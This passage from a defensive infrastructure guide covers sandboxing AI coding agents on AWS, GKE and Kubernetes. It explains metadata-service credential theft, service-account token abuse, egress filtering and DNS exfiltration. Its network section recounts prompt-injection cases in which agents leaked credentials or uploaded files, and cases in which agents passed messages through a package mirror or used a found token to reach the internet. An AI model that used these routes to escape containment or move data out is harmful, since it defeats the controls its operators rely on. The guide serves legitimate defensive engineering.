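| Hop limit of 1 | The container is only one hop away, or the machine still accepts version 1 |
| Token required | Any program that can send its own requests gets a token |

A cluster node can combine a role with few permissions, a rule that drops the agent's traffic to the metadata service, a hop limit of 1 and required tokens.

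### Credentials meant for containers

Blocking the usual address still leaves other sources of credentials. ECS can give each task its own role, and the task's containers fetch that role's credentials from 169.254.170.2. EKS has a similar feature called Pod Identity, in which a small program on each node provides credentials to pods at 169.254.170.23, or at fd00:ec2::23 on IPv6.

Task and pod roles improve on the machine role because each workload gets only the rights it needs. But any code in the pod, including a malicious package, can fetch the pod's credentials. The coding agent's pod therefore shouldn't have such a role, and the rule on the node should also drop traffic to the addresses that serve these credentials.

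An administrator can block every link-local address, from 169.254.0.0 to 169.254.255.255, as long as they make exceptions for what the runtime needs, since AWS also provides name lookups and the correct time through link-local addresses.

Separate roles don't protect much if containers can still reach the machine role. Latacora describes an attack, ECScape, in which a container with a weak role fetched the node's credentials from the metadata service. It used them to pose as the ECS program that manages the node, and ECS sent it the credentials of every task on that machine. AWS has since changed its documentation to tell customers to block containers from reaching the metadata service. However, a container on the host's network needs a setting that lets it use its task role, and in Latacora's tests that setting also left the machine's metadata service open. Latacora found no practical workaround,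 so an agent should never run on the host's network.

Google's managed Kubernetes, GKE, takes a different approach. Its Workload Identity Federation feature runs a metadata server on each node. The server intercepts requests that pods send to the usual metadata address and returns a token for the requesting pod's own identity. Programs that rely on a metadata service therefore keep working. The coding agent should have an identity to which the company has granted no permissions, so that its token is of little use. Pods on the host's network may bypass the node's server and reach the machine's own metadata service, which is another reason to forbid host networking.

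### A microVM with its own metadata service

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is an AWS service for running agents and their tools. Its Code Interpreter runs code that agents write. Each session gets its own Firecracker microVM, and customers can choose a "sandbox" network mode that AWS described as "complete isolation with no external network access".

Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* shows what that description left out: code in a sandboxed session can read credentials that also work outside it. A customer can attach an execution role to the interpreter so that its code can use Amazon's S3 storage, for example. The code gets the role's credentials from a metadata service inside the microVM, at the same address as on an ordinary AWS machine. Sonrai Security's researcher read the credentials from a sandboxed session and used them on another computer to access AWS services that the session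 itself couldn't reach, because the network mode restricted only the session's own connections.

The only obstacle in AgentCore was a filter that refused submitted code containing certain text associated with the metadata service, and the researcher easily got around it. Such a filter checks code before it runs, but a program can build the service's address while running, and there are countless ways to write one that does. A rule that checks each packet's destination avoids this problem because the destination is the same however the code is written. Text filters can catch careless attempts, but builders shouldn't treat one as a boundary.

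When Sonrai Security reported this, AWS replied that access to the credentials was expected and that customers were responsible for limiting the role. It then published *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, which warns that any code inside the virtual machine can read the credentials, whatever the network mode. AWS is right that the customer chooses the role's permissions, but a customer who read "complete isolation" could reasonably have assumed that nobody could use those permissions from outside.

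The design was still in place in mid-2026. BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* found it in four parts of AgentCore, including the one that hosts complete agents. In that part, a user with a single cloud permission can run commands as root inside the microVM and read the role's credentials, bypassing the model and its safeguards. An AWS policy that grants full access to AgentCore includes this permission, so some employees may have it without knowing.

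AWS's changes have been modest. In 2026, it repeated the warning in its security guidance for AgentCore. AWS's *RuntimeMetadataConfiguration* also describes a setting that makes the microVM accept only token-based requests. This helps against forged requests, for the same reasons as version 2 on ordinary machines, but not against code running in the microVM. In its own tests, BeyondTrust fetched a token first and still got the credentials.

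Code Interpreter and the AgentCore browser can both run without a role, and then they have no credentials to leak. BeyondTrust recommends this whenever the code doesn't need AWS. The parts that host whole agents require a role, so the customer has to give that role as few permissions as possible. If an agent repeatedly needs the same few cloud operations, Sonrai Security suggests putting them in a separate function that accepts only fixed parameters. The function then has the permissions, and the agent can only call it.

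Firecracker can also offer its guests a metadata service of its own. This service answers guests' requests before they reach the host's network, so the rule that protects the node's metadata service can't block it. It is off unless the operator configures it, and the coding agent has no use for it. A company that runs Firecracker itself and turns the service on should assume that the agent will read whatever it contains.

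### What stops working

Blocking the metadata service only for the runtimes breaks much less than turning it off for the whole node, because the node's own software keeps its access. Some programs inside the runtimes will still fail, and the company needs to replace each one before the developers who depend on it find a way to unblock the service.

| What fails | What it wanted from the service | Replacement |
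|---|---|---|
| Start-up scripts | The machine's address, region or user data | Settings in the container image, or in environment variables when the task starts |
| Cloud libraries | Credentials and the region | For tests, dummy credentials and a local imitation of the cloud service. For real work, a trusted service outside the runtime |
| Log agents | The machine's identity and the right to send logs | One log collector on each node, outside the runtimes, with a role that can only write logs |
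| Container image builds on AWS | Credentials, across at least two hops | A separate build machine |

Cloud libraries are likely to cause the most trouble. AWS's *IMDS credential provider* lists the metadata service as one place where Amazon's libraries look for credentials. If the service doesn't respond, some libraries retry and then fall back to version 1, so a test may hang before it fails. Setting AWS_EC2_METADATA_DISABLED to "true" in the runtime turns off these lookups.

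AWS suggests two ways to deal with the delay. Passing settings such as the region directly to the container is safe. Raising the hop limit to 2 fixes the test but reopens the service to every container on the node that has no other block. Image builds are another reason people may want to raise the limit, since AWS's *InstanceMetadataOptions* says that they need at least two hops when the machine requires tokens. The company should move such builds to another machine and leave the limit on the agents' nodes at 1.

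Some tests need a real cloud account, for instance to check that a program can write to actual storage. The coding agent shouldn't get the node's credentials for these tests. The company can instead run them in its ordinary build system after a person has reviewed the pull request, or use a credential broker, which a later section covers.

### Settings for the coding agent's nodes

On AWS, the company cannot remove the role from its Kubernetes nodes or turn off their metadata service, so it uses every measure ranked below those two.

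| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Node role | Only what the node needs to join the cluster, connect pods and download images |
| User data | No passwords or keys |
| Metadata version | Tokens required on every machine in the account |
| Hop limit | 1, set in the launch settings for the agents' nodes |
| IPv6 version of the service | Off |
| Traffic from the agent's pods | Dropped on the node for the machine's metadata addresses and for the container and pod credential addresses, on IPv4 and IPv6 |
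| Host networking | Refused for the agent's pods |
| Pod Identity | No role for the agent's pods |
| Firecracker's own metadata service | Off |

The package mirror needs the same protection because it fetches things for the agent. It should run on a different node, with its traffic to the metadata addresses dropped. If the mirror needs cloud storage for its packages, the company should use Pod Identity to give it a role that can reach only that storage. The mirror then has to keep its route to the pod credential address, and someone could try to exploit that route with a forged request. EKS returns those credentials only for requests that include a token from a file in the pod, so the forger would also have to obtain that token.

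## Keeping the agent away from the orchestrator

Blocking the metadata service keeps the node's cloud credentials away from the agent, but by default the pod still has its own service-account token, in a file that any program in the pod can read. The harm from a stolen token depends on the account's permissions. Many accounts have almost none, but at Hugging Face the storage driver's account had enough to take over a node.

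### Four ways to control a cluster

| Interface | What someone with full access can do | What limits access |
|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes API | Start, change and delete pods, read Secrets, issue tokens, change permissions | Permissions for each account, then admission rules |
| Node agent | Run commands in any container on its node | The node agent's own login and permission settings |
| Container engine's socket | Start any container on the node, with any settings | File permissions on the socket |
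| Cloud provider's API | Create and delete nodes, copy their disks, change who administers a managed cluster | Cloud permissions |

When a request reaches the Kubernetes API, Kubernetes identifies the sender and checks whether that account may perform this action on this kind of object. Admission rules then examine the request's contents, and only they can distinguish an ordinary new pod from one that would have access to the node's whole disk.

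The other interfaces bypass these rules. Containers started through the engine's socket never appear in the Kubernetes API, so pod rules don't apply to them. Direct requests to the node agent bypass both the admission rules and the cluster's audit log, according to Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices*.

The node agent, or kubelet, listens on port 10250 of every node. By default, it accepts unauthenticated requests and allows any action they request, according to Kubernetes' *Kubelet authentication/authorization*. Most set-up tools change this. For example, kubeadm turns off anonymous access (GoLinuxCloud, *Protect Kubernetes Node Metadata and Kubelet Endpoints*). A company that configured its own nodes should check both the authentication and authorization settings.

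An account with "get" access to nodes/proxy can run commands in any container on the node, even though the permission looks read-only. This is possible because some of the node agent's command functions start with a web request that Kubernetes classifies as a read. Kubernetes 1.36 made narrower permissions standard for listing a node's pods and checking its health, so monitoring tools that do only those things no longer need nodes/proxy.

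### Why creating a pod can mean controlling a node

Unless an admission rule forbids it, anyone with permission to create pods can specify one that runs in privileged mode and mounts the node's whole disk. They can then use that pod to change any file on the node, without exploiting a flaw.

Someone who can create pods, even unprivileged ones, in a namespace (a named division of the cluster) can mount any Secret there and run the pods as any of its service accounts. They can therefore do everything that any of those accounts can do, and Kubernetes advises administrators to treat boundaries within a namespace as weak.

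A few other permissions have similar effects. An account that can create persistent volumes can point one to a directory on a node. An account that can list Secrets can read their contents, because the list includes them. An account that can change a namespace's labels may be able to switch off the rules against privileged pods, since Kubernetes stores that setting in a label.

### The identities within a pod's reach

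A pod runs as its namespace's default service account unless its specification names another. On a standard cluster this account can do very little, but administrators sometimes give it more permissions to get one program working. Every other pod that uses the account then gets those permissions too.

In *Breached in 86 seconds*, Microsoft security researchers Sharma and Sedai (2026) reconstructed an attack on a pod that ran an AI model on the company's managed Kubernetes. Credentials left the cluster 86 seconds after a malicious package arrived, and the attacker never had to escape the container. Sharma and Sedai warn that one such pod can expose service-account tokens, build-system credentials and access to the Azure account. They also found that 51% of the workload identities they observed in production were completely inactive, so companies could probably remove many of them without breaking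 anything.

The node has its own identity, usually a certificate on its disk, which an agent can steal by breaking out of its pod. On EKS, the agent can also get the node's identity through the metadata service, as happened at Hugging Face. Kubernetes cannot revoke a certificate before it expires, according to *Authenticating*. The certificate lets its holder read the Secrets that pods on that node use, but according to Kubernetes' *Using Node Authorization*, current versions don't let a node read pods assigned to other nodes.

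An attacker with root access to the node can also read the token file of every pod on it. Kata doesn't prevent this, because the node agent writes the tokens on the host before Kata passes them to the guest. *Mitigating RBAC-Based Privilege Escalation in Popular Kubernetes Platforms*, by Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that in half the platforms studied, escaping any container had once been enough to take over the whole cluster, because every node ran infrastructure pods with powerful tokens. The platforms have since fixed their own components, but Unit 42 warned that add-ons could bring the problem back.

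### How Kubernetes issues a token

1. When a pod needs a token, the node agent sends a request to the API server, the program that answers the Kubernetes API. The request names the service account, the pod, an audience and a lifetime.
2. The API server checks that the node may make this request, then signs a token containing those details.
3. The node agent writes the token to a file in the pod and replaces it before it expires.
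4. A program in the pod sends the token with its requests. The API server checks the signature, audience and expiry time, and whether the pod still exists.

A token's audience is the service that should accept it. Kubernetes' *KEP-1205* (2019) explains that older tokens had no audience, so any service that received one could use it to impersonate the sender elsewhere. If a pod sends a storage service a token made only for that service, the service can't use it on the Kubernetes API. But an audience doesn't reduce the account's permissions. It also doesn't stop anyone allowed to request tokens from requesting one that the API server will accept, as trackr.live points out.

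The default lifetime is supposed to be one hour, but the API server normally makes automatic tokens valid for a year. A one-hour limit would have broken many older programs, which read their token once and never reload it. The API server identifies automatic tokens by their requested lifetime of 3,607 seconds. In the forum thread *Wrong "exp" date in projected serviceaccount token*, a user found that requesting 3,606 or 3,608 seconds produced a token that expired after about an hour.

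An administrator can turn the extension off with an API-server option, as the security company Tenable recommends. Customers of a managed cluster often can't change that option, but they can turn off the automatic token and, for pods that need a token, request one with a different lifetime.

The token's link to its pod is usually more useful than its expiry time. The API server rejects the token about a minute after the pod's scheduled deletion time, even if the token has months left before it expires. Destroying a runtime therefore invalidates this kind of token, whereas a stolen cloud credential stays valid.

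Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts* describes exceptions. A service that checks only a token's signature and expiry time will keep accepting the token after the pod is gone. To avoid this, the service has to check with the API server that the token is still valid. Administrators can also create permanent tokens and store them in Secrets. Kubernetes has no way to revoke a single short-lived token, so an administrator has to delete the pod or replace the service account, which cancels all the account's tokens.

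Someone who steals a token can use it from any computer that can reach the API server. According to Kubernetes (2025), version 1.33 adds a unique identifier and the node's name to each token, which helps investigators trace it. But the API server doesn't check that requests with the token come from that node.

### Limits on a node's identity

A built-in admission rule, NodeRestriction, limits what someone can change with a stolen node identity. A node can edit only its own record and the pods assigned to it, and each token it requests must belong to a pod. The rule works only if the API server's start-up options enable it, so a company that runs its own control plane should check those options.

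NodeRestriction also limits a compromised node's ability to attract other pods. Administrators often use labels to choose which nodes run a program. If payment pods run on any node labelled "pool=payments", a compromised node could add that label to itself and receive a payment pod along with its Secrets. NodeRestriction doesn't stop this because it controls only labels with Kubernetes' own prefixes. The company should therefore use a label starting with node-restriction.kubernetes.io/, which nodes can't add to themselves. It should also put a taint on the agents' nodes. A taint keeps away pods without explicit permission to run there, and a node can't remove its own.

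The rule covers only nodes whose identities follow a standard naming format, and it doesn't stop a node from reading the Secrets of its own pods. It also doesn't apply when an attacker uses another pod's token, because Kubernetes then treats the request as coming from that pod's account.

Before version 1.33, released in April 2025, Kubernetes let a node request tokens for any audience (*KEP-4412*, 2024). A compromised node could therefore get a token for an outside password store that none of its pods used. By default, a node can now request tokens only for audiences that its pods already use or that an administrator has approved. An approval with a wildcard can remove this protection by covering every audience and every service account.

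This limit very likely would not have stopped the token request at Hugging Face, according to trackr.live. In almost every pod with an automatic token, the token's audience is already the API server, so a node can still request tokens for that audience. Storage drivers usually run a pod on every node, which would explain why the node could get the driver's token.

Both protections therefore depend on which pods share the node. Kubernetes recommends keeping pods with powerful permissions away from untrusted ones. The agents' nodes still need networking software and perhaps a storage driver. Many storage drivers have a separate part that manages storage for the whole cluster. That part can run on other nodes with the broader permissions, so the driver's pod on each agent node needs very few permissions.

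### The coding agent's manifest

The coding agent never needs the Kubernetes API, so its pod should have no token. A manifest is the text file that describes an object to Kubernetes. This is the relevant part of the pod's manifest:

```yaml
spec:
  runtimeClassName: kata
  automountServiceAccountToken: false
  nodeSelector:
    node-restriction.kubernetes.io/pool: agents
  securityContext:
    runAsNonRoot: true
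    seccompProfile: {type: RuntimeDefault}
  containers:
  - name: agent
    securityContext:
      privileged: false
      allowPrivilegeEscalation: false
      capabilities: {drop: ["ALL"]}
```

The full manifest also needs permission to run on the tainted nodes. It should contain no host directories and no host networking.

A careful manifest doesn't help if somebody later submits a different one, so the namespace should enforce the same limits. Kubernetes has a built-in set of rules, the "restricted" standard, that rejects privileged pods, host networking and host mounts. One label turns it on:

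```yaml
kind: Namespace
metadata:
  name: coding-agents
  labels:
    pod-security.kubernetes.io/enforce: restricted
```

This standard doesn't require Kata or forbid tokens. Turning tokens off on the service account isn't enough either, because a pod's own setting takes precedence, according to Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods*. A pod can also request a token through a separate volume. A custom admission policy can check for all of this:

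```yaml
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: [""]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["CREATE"]
      resources: ["pods"]
  validations:
  - expression: "has(object.spec.runtimeClassName) && object.spec.runtimeClassName == 'kata'"
  - expression: "has(object.spec.automountServiceAccountToken) && !object.spec.automountServiceAccountToken"
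  - expression: "!has(object.spec.volumes) || object.spec.volumes.all(v, !has(v.projected) && !has(v.secret))"
```

The last line rejects the volume types that usually deliver tokens and Secrets. The policy has no effect until the administrator adds a binding that applies it to the agents' namespace. The namespace should also contain no Secrets, because a pod can load them as environment variables, which this policy doesn't check.

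The network should refuse connections to the control plane even if a token gets into the pod by mistake. Kubernetes network policies can only allow traffic, so the safest start is a policy that selects every pod and allows nothing:

```yaml
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: closed
  namespace: coding-agents
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes: [Ingress, Egress]
```

The company can then add the few routes the agent needs, but not routes to the API server's internal or public address. If the agent reaches the internet through a proxy, the proxy also has to block that public address.

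Depending on the cluster's network software, a pod may still be able to reach its own node even if the network policy forbids it. A firewall rule on the node should therefore drop traffic from the AI agents' pods to the node agent's port, 10250.

### Where the launcher belongs

The launcher, the program that creates the runtimes, needs some access to the Kubernetes API. It should run outside the runtimes, in its own namespace, on nodes that don't run agents. If its service account were in the agents' namespace, anyone who could create a pod there could assign that account to the pod and get the launcher's API access.

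With Agent Sandbox, the launcher needs permission only to create, check and delete claims:

```yaml
kind: Role
metadata:
  name: launcher
  namespace: coding-agents
rules:
- apiGroups: ["extensions.agents.x-k8s.io"]
  resources: ["sandboxclaims"]
  verbs: ["create", "get", "delete"]
```

It shouldn't have permission to create sandboxes directly, because each sandbox's description contains a full pod specification. Agent Sandbox's own controller still creates the pods, so it should also run on trusted nodes. Since a claim can specify its own volumes, the admission policy still has to check each new pod.

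The launcher's interface should be just as narrow. For the coding agent, it can accept a task number, a repository from an approved list and a commit. It sets the image, the time limit and everything else itself. If it accepted an image name and a list of mounts, its callers would in effect have permission to create pods, and the launcher would be a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler.

The company's task system should call the launcher, and the coding agent shouldn't be able to reach the launcher. Some designs do let an agent request extra runtimes, for instance to try two fixes at once. In those designs, the launcher should cap the number for each task and give the new runtimes no more access than the first one.

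The program that collects the patch and test report may need permission to run commands in pods, because Kubernetes' usual tool for copying files does so by running a command in the pod. The program should have a separate identity with that permission only in the agents' namespace.

### Namespace, node pool, cluster or cloud account

A company can separate its agents from its other programs at several levels. The table compares these levels, assuming an attacker has gained root on one of the agents' nodes.

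| What the agents have to themselves | What the attacker gets | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| A namespace | Files, tokens and Secrets of every pod that happens to share the node | Programs on other nodes, if none of the stolen tokens can control them |
| A node pool | Other agents' tasks and the tokens of system pods on the node | The company's other programs, if those system pods have few permissions |
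| A cluster | The same, and perhaps the agents' whole cluster | The production cluster, if the two share no credentials |
| A cloud account with its own cluster | The same, plus whatever the node's role permits in that account | Production storage, backups and machines, if no identity can enter both accounts |

Namespaces organise permissions but don't control which pods share a node. Node pools control this, but their nodes must still reach the shared API server. Certitude's *Kubernetes RBAC Security Pitfalls* recommends separate clusters with separate nodes for companies that want to isolate security failures. Each cluster also needs its own credentials, because a connector credential shared between clusters undid this separation at Hugging Face.

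Keeping agents' work in its own cloud account limits the damage from permission mistakes. If the node's role can accidentally read every storage folder in an account that contains only agents' work, the mistake exposes only that work.

The coding agent needs nothing from the production cluster, so a company starting from scratch should run it in a cluster in a separate account. A company that already runs agents in its main cluster can start by reserving a node pool for them, but should move them to a cluster in a separate account if it can't keep powerful system pods off those nodes.

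### Agents that operate a cluster

Some agents have to use the control plane because their job is to run the cluster. They read logs, investigate alerts and fix failing programs. The company can't remove their access entirely, so it has to choose which actions they may take.

Podala Narasimha's reference architecture, published in October 2026, gives an agent no direct route to the Kubernetes API. The agent sends each request to a gateway, which checks the action and its details before passing the request to a tool server, a small program with its own limited permissions. The agent can read what it needs without approval. It can also propose changes as pull requests, which a person reviews before separate software applies them. A person must approve each specific request to change production directly, and the design blocks all deletions in production.

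An admission policy repeats some of these limits at the API server, in case an agent steals a token and bypasses the gateway. It rejects attempts to delete workloads, reduce them to zero copies, or change workloads in the control plane's namespaces. To guard against instructions planted in logs, the design has one agent read the logs and pass a summary to a second agent, which plans actions. If the planner still tries to shut down a program, the gateway should refuse the request, and if the gateway fails, the API server should refuse it.

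Read-only access can also be too broad. Podala Narasimha's roles exclude Secrets, token requests and running commands in pods. If an administrator instead gives an agent "get" access to everything in the cluster, the agent can use nodes/proxy to run commands in every container.

Podala Narasimha did not test the design. The paper reasons through four attacks and proposes experiments, but it reports no measurements and no attempt to break the sample policies. A builder who copied those policies would have to fill some gaps. For example, the sample admission policy applies only to accounts in the agents' namespace, but in the full design the requests come from tool servers in another namespace. The architecture calls for rules covering those servers, so the builder has to add their accounts to the policy.

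The paper also suggests letting an agent act under the identity of the person who asked for the work, so that it can't exceed that person's permissions. This defends well against the confused-deputy problem, but Kubernetes then treats the person as the sender of the agent's requests, so a rule that looks for agents' accounts no longer applies. The sample policy also covers only two kinds of workload, so the agent's permissions have to prevent it from deleting anything else, such as disks and whole namespaces.

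Kubernetes rules can't protect resources that the agent reaches outside Kubernetes. At PocketOS, the deletion went through the cloud provider's interface, which Kubernetes admission policies don't check. An agent that manages cloud resources needs equivalent limits in the cloud account, with backups that the agent's identity can't delete.

### Coding agents that build containers

Some projects start a database in a container for their tests, and others build a container image. The easiest way to support this is to mount the node's container-engine socket in the agent's pod, but that gives the agent control of the node. It also bypasses the microVM, because containers started through the socket run directly on the node.

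If the agent only needs to build an image, it can use a rootless builder such as Buildah. The builder runs as an ordinary user but creates a user namespace, in which that user appears to be root. It can then install system packages in the image without real root access to the machine. Default system-call filters often block creating user namespaces, so the administrator may have to loosen the filter. This exposes more of the host's kernel to attack in an ordinary container, but in a Kata pod it mainly exposes the guest's kernel.

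Tests that start several containers may need a full engine such as Docker, which the agent can run inside its microVM. The engine normally needs root in the guest and often privileged mode, which the restricted standard forbids. The company can create a second namespace for these tasks, with an admission policy that allows privileged mode only under Kata and still rejects host mounts and host networking. It must also prevent Kata from passing the host's devices into the guest. The launcher should use this namespace only for repositories that need it.

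The agent needs the image only for its own tests, so it doesn't need permission to upload the image to the company's registry. After a colleague approves and merges the pull request, the company's ordinary build system can build the production image.

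## Network access and credentials for an isolated agent

The coding agent's pod now has no credentials, and its network policy blocks all traffic. The agent is well contained, but it can't install a package, call a model or open a pull request. Each route the company opens for these jobs can also carry data out. Tuttle (2026) points out in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* that with an open network, code following a planted instruction can upload whatever it can read.

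The company can avoid some of these routes. The outside program that collects the patch can also open the pull request. The agent's loop can run outside too and send only commands into the runtime, which then needs no route to the model. With both changes, the runtime needs a route only for packages. But many companies want the agent to use the code host directly, so that it can read a failed build or a reviewer's comment and try again. The example below assumes this direct access.

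### What a network filter can check

Suppose the agent downloads a package over an encrypted connection:

1. The runtime looks up the registry's name and gets an address.
2. It connects to that address.
3. It sends the registry's name unencrypted, in a field called SNI (Server Name Indication), so that the server can present the right certificate.
4. Both sides set up encryption, and the runtime sends its request. The request contains a method such as GET or POST, a path, headers and sometimes a body. The Host header names the site again.

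An egress policy can check the traffic at any of these steps.

| Egress policy | What it checks | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| No network | Nothing, since it drops all traffic | Routes around the filter, such as name lookups |
| List of addresses | The destination's address | Other sites at the same address, and everything the runtime sends |
| List of names | The unencrypted name | The path, the account, the content, and a different name inside the encryption |
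| Inspecting proxy | The full request | Data hidden in permitted requests, and what the destination does with them |
| Open internet | Nothing | Everything |

Address lists work for any kind of traffic, so they suit a private database at a fixed address. They work poorly for public websites, which often change or share addresses. Combining address and name rules can also leave gaps. According to Vercel's *Sandbox firewall*, allowing a range of addresses lets code connect to any address in it, regardless of the name rules. If a policy lists address ranges but no names, the runtime can also look up any name on the internet.

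Many sandboxes for coding agents filter network traffic by domain name. Anthropic says that the built-in proxy in Claude Code's local sandbox allows or blocks traffic based on the requested name, without decrypting it. Filtering this way is simple and breaks few programs, but a runtime can put an approved name in the unencrypted field and a different one in the encrypted Host header. Many providers reject such requests, but if one provider hosts both sites and accepts the mismatch, the request reaches the unapproved site. Vercel recommends either approving only narrow domain names whose servers host nothing else or decrypting the traffic.

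To decrypt the runtime's encrypted traffic, the operator creates a certificate authority and makes the runtime's programs trust it. The proxy can then present itself to the runtime as the registry, read the request and open its own encrypted connection to the real registry. Cloudflare (2026) creates a separate authority for each sandbox and keeps its private key outside, so code in the sandbox can't use the key to impersonate websites. Programs with their own lists of trusted authorities will fail until someone configures them to trust the operator's authority.

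A proxy that reads full requests can also restrict their HTTP methods. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an option that allows only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which normally retrieve information without changing anything. This blocks most uploads, but a program can still put stolen data in the URL it requests, and whoever runs the destination server can read it.

An empty allowlist is worth testing. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes a bug in Anthropic's open-source sandbox, which failed to enforce its network limits when the allowlist was empty. Anthropic fixed the bug in version 0.0.16.

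Some products, including Vercel's and Deno's sandboxes, allow open internet access by default. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives an example of the danger. A user asks Codex to fix a bug, and the bug report contains a command that sends the latest commit message to a stranger's server. Codex runs the command because it looks like a way to reproduce the bug.

Training a model to refuse doesn't reliably prevent it from leaking credentials. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that told it to read a file of cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, the model's safeguards had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outbound network traffic would have stopped the transfer.

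### Approved sites that accept uploads

An agent can send data out through any approved site where people can store it. Anthropic learned this from an outsider's report about Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, which runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The virtual machine needed Anthropic's API, so the network filter allowed traffic to it. A malicious file contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key, and Claude used the key to upload the user's files through that API to the attacker's account.

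Anthropic now suggests thinking of each allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because approving a site also approves everything the site can do. It added a proxy that passes requests to its API only if they carry the virtual machine's own session token, so the attacker's key no longer works. Anthropic also noticed that gVisor and the virtual machine software held up, while the filter it built itself failed. A company should probably use an established proxy where it can, and test any part it writes itself especially thoroughly.

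Ready-made allowlists often include sites where anyone can store data. Docker warns that approving github.com gives an agent access to anything users publish there and a possible way to send data out. The default list for Anthropic's cloud sessions includes every subdomain of amazonaws.com, as well as storage.googleapis.com. Anyone can rent storage at either, so a misled agent with an attacker's key could upload the company's code there.

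Some sites also run programs for their users. On 26 May 2026, OpenAI agents that could browse through a web cache found six publicly exposed Hugging Face tokens. One agent used a token to publish a small program on Hugging Face that fetched other websites on request, so access to Hugging Face gave it access to much of the internet.

An approved server can pass data on without its owner knowing. Smalley (2026) reports in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that the security company AIR found a flaw in Vercel Sandbox's filtering that let code leak data through an approved server to an unapproved one. AIR published the finding in October 2026. Its co-founder Niv Hoffman said that Vercel needed time to work out a fix and that AIR had found no sign of real attacks.

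The leak depended on how the approved server handled certificates. Vercel's firewall passes ordinary approved connections through without decrypting them, so the server directly processes whatever the runtime sends. A proxy that accepts the runtime's connection and opens a separate one to the server should prevent the leak, if it handles certificates safely and has a filter on its own traffic.

Before approving a site, the company should therefore find out what an agent could store there, whose account it could use, and whether the site fetches addresses or runs code on request. The coding agent needs very few sites, so the company can write its own list instead of adopting a vendor's.

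### Name lookups as a way out

A runtime can leak data through DNS lookups, even if it never connects to a website. When a program looks up a domain name, a server called a resolver passes the query along until it reaches a server that the domain's owner controls. The program can put data in the name it looks up, and the owner's server can send data back in its answer. A filter that checks only connections will miss this exchange.

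In April 2026, Unit 42 reported that code in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore's sandbox mode could exchange data with outside servers through DNS lookups, although AWS had described the mode as completely isolated. The section on metadata covers AgentCore's exposed credentials.

BeyondTrust (2026) had reported the same problem to AWS in September 2025. AWS released a fix on 1 November but soon withdrew it, and in December decided to change the documentation instead. AWS said sandbox mode needed lookups to reach its S3 storage service. For complete isolation, it recommended VPC mode, which connects the code to a private network that the customer controls. BeyondTrust published its findings in March 2026, and AWS closed the leak on 15 April.

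Customers who moved to VPC mode also had to configure a separate product, Route 53 Resolver DNS Firewall, which restricts the names that code can look up. *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, a set of tests from 26 April, found that VPC mode still leaked DNS lookups without the firewall. Sonrai Security's *Global S3* then found that S3 was another way out of sandbox mode. Anyone can rent storage on S3, so this is the same upload problem.

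Like AWS, Docker Sandboxes missed DNS lookups. OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, reports that Docker Sandboxes applied its list of approved sites to web traffic but let code look up any domain name.

The surest defence is to give the runtime no DNS resolver. The runtime sends each request to a proxy at a fixed address, and the proxy looks up the destination only after approving its name. Pluto Security found this setup in Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents, where the container's resolver settings were empty and all traffic went through an outside proxy. Programs that ignore proxy settings will fail with this setup. According to Tuttle, Vercel avoids this problem by having the host redirect connections and DNS lookups to a firewall, which applies the same list of names to both.

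On the coding agent's cluster, the closed network policy already blocks DNS lookups. Administrators often make an exception for the cluster's own resolver because so many programs expect one, but that resolver normally forwards queries for external names to the internet. The company shouldn't make this exception for the agent's pods. The rule on the node should also drop the pods' traffic to the link-local address of AWS's DNS resolver.

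### Package mirrors and other shared services

A company's own package mirror is safer than a direct route to the public registries, because the company decides what the mirror does. But every run can reach the mirror, so it is part of the isolation boundary, as the message board in OpenAI's mirror showed.

| Rule for the mirror | How to apply it | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Runs can only read | A trusted process adds the packages | One run leaving files for another |
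| Each run has its own credential | The launcher issues it and cancels it when the task ends | A stolen credential working later, and one run acting under another's name |
| The mirror can't fetch arbitrary addresses | It accepts only package names and versions, and a filter elsewhere limits it to the registries | Runs using the mirror to reach the internet |
| Runs share no space for messages | The mirror has no uploads, and no public list of requests or folders | Runs communicating through names and paths |

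The last rule is easy to break by accident. OpenAI found that agents passed messages to one another without needing permission to write a file. They requested addresses with text in them, and a shared index page listed those addresses where other agents could read them.

Package names in the Go programming language usually include the web address that hosts the code, so a mirror that fetches any Go package on request will contact almost any address. The company should therefore approve Go packages by name.

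Even a good mirror can leak a little information between runs if it fetches packages on demand. A package arrives faster if another run has already requested it, so two runs could signal to each other through download times, much as Lampson's programs did by varying the load on a machine. Most companies can accept such a slow channel. A company that can't should fill the mirror in advance and refuse requests for anything else.

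Other shared services need similar limits. A log collector should accept entries from a run without letting any run read them. If the tests need a database, it should run inside the runtime or start empty for each task. A gateway to the model should add the company's API key itself and should not store conversations where another run could open them.

### How a credential broker opens a pull request

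Suppose a coding agent is working on task 4127 in a repository called shop/checkout. It needs little authority to read packages, but to open a pull request it needs permission to write to the company's code. A credential broker is a service outside the runtime that adds the real credential to approved requests.

1. The launcher tells the broker that task 4127 may read shop/checkout, push to the branch agent/4127 and open one pull request from that branch.
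2. The launcher starts the runtime and puts a placeholder where programs expect the code host's token. The code host would reject the placeholder.
3. The agent commits its fix and pushes it. The request goes to the broker, which is the runtime's only route to the code host.
4. The broker identifies the task from the runtime's network connection, or from a credential that works only with the broker. It ignores any task number in the request, since the agent could write a false one.
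5. The broker decrypts the request and checks the repository, the branch and the action. If the task doesn't permit them, it returns an error.
6. The broker replaces the placeholder with the real token, sends the request over a new encrypted connection, and records it.
7. The agent asks to open the pull request. The broker makes the same checks, and also checks which branch the pull request would change.
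8. When the task ends, the launcher cancels the task's permissions.

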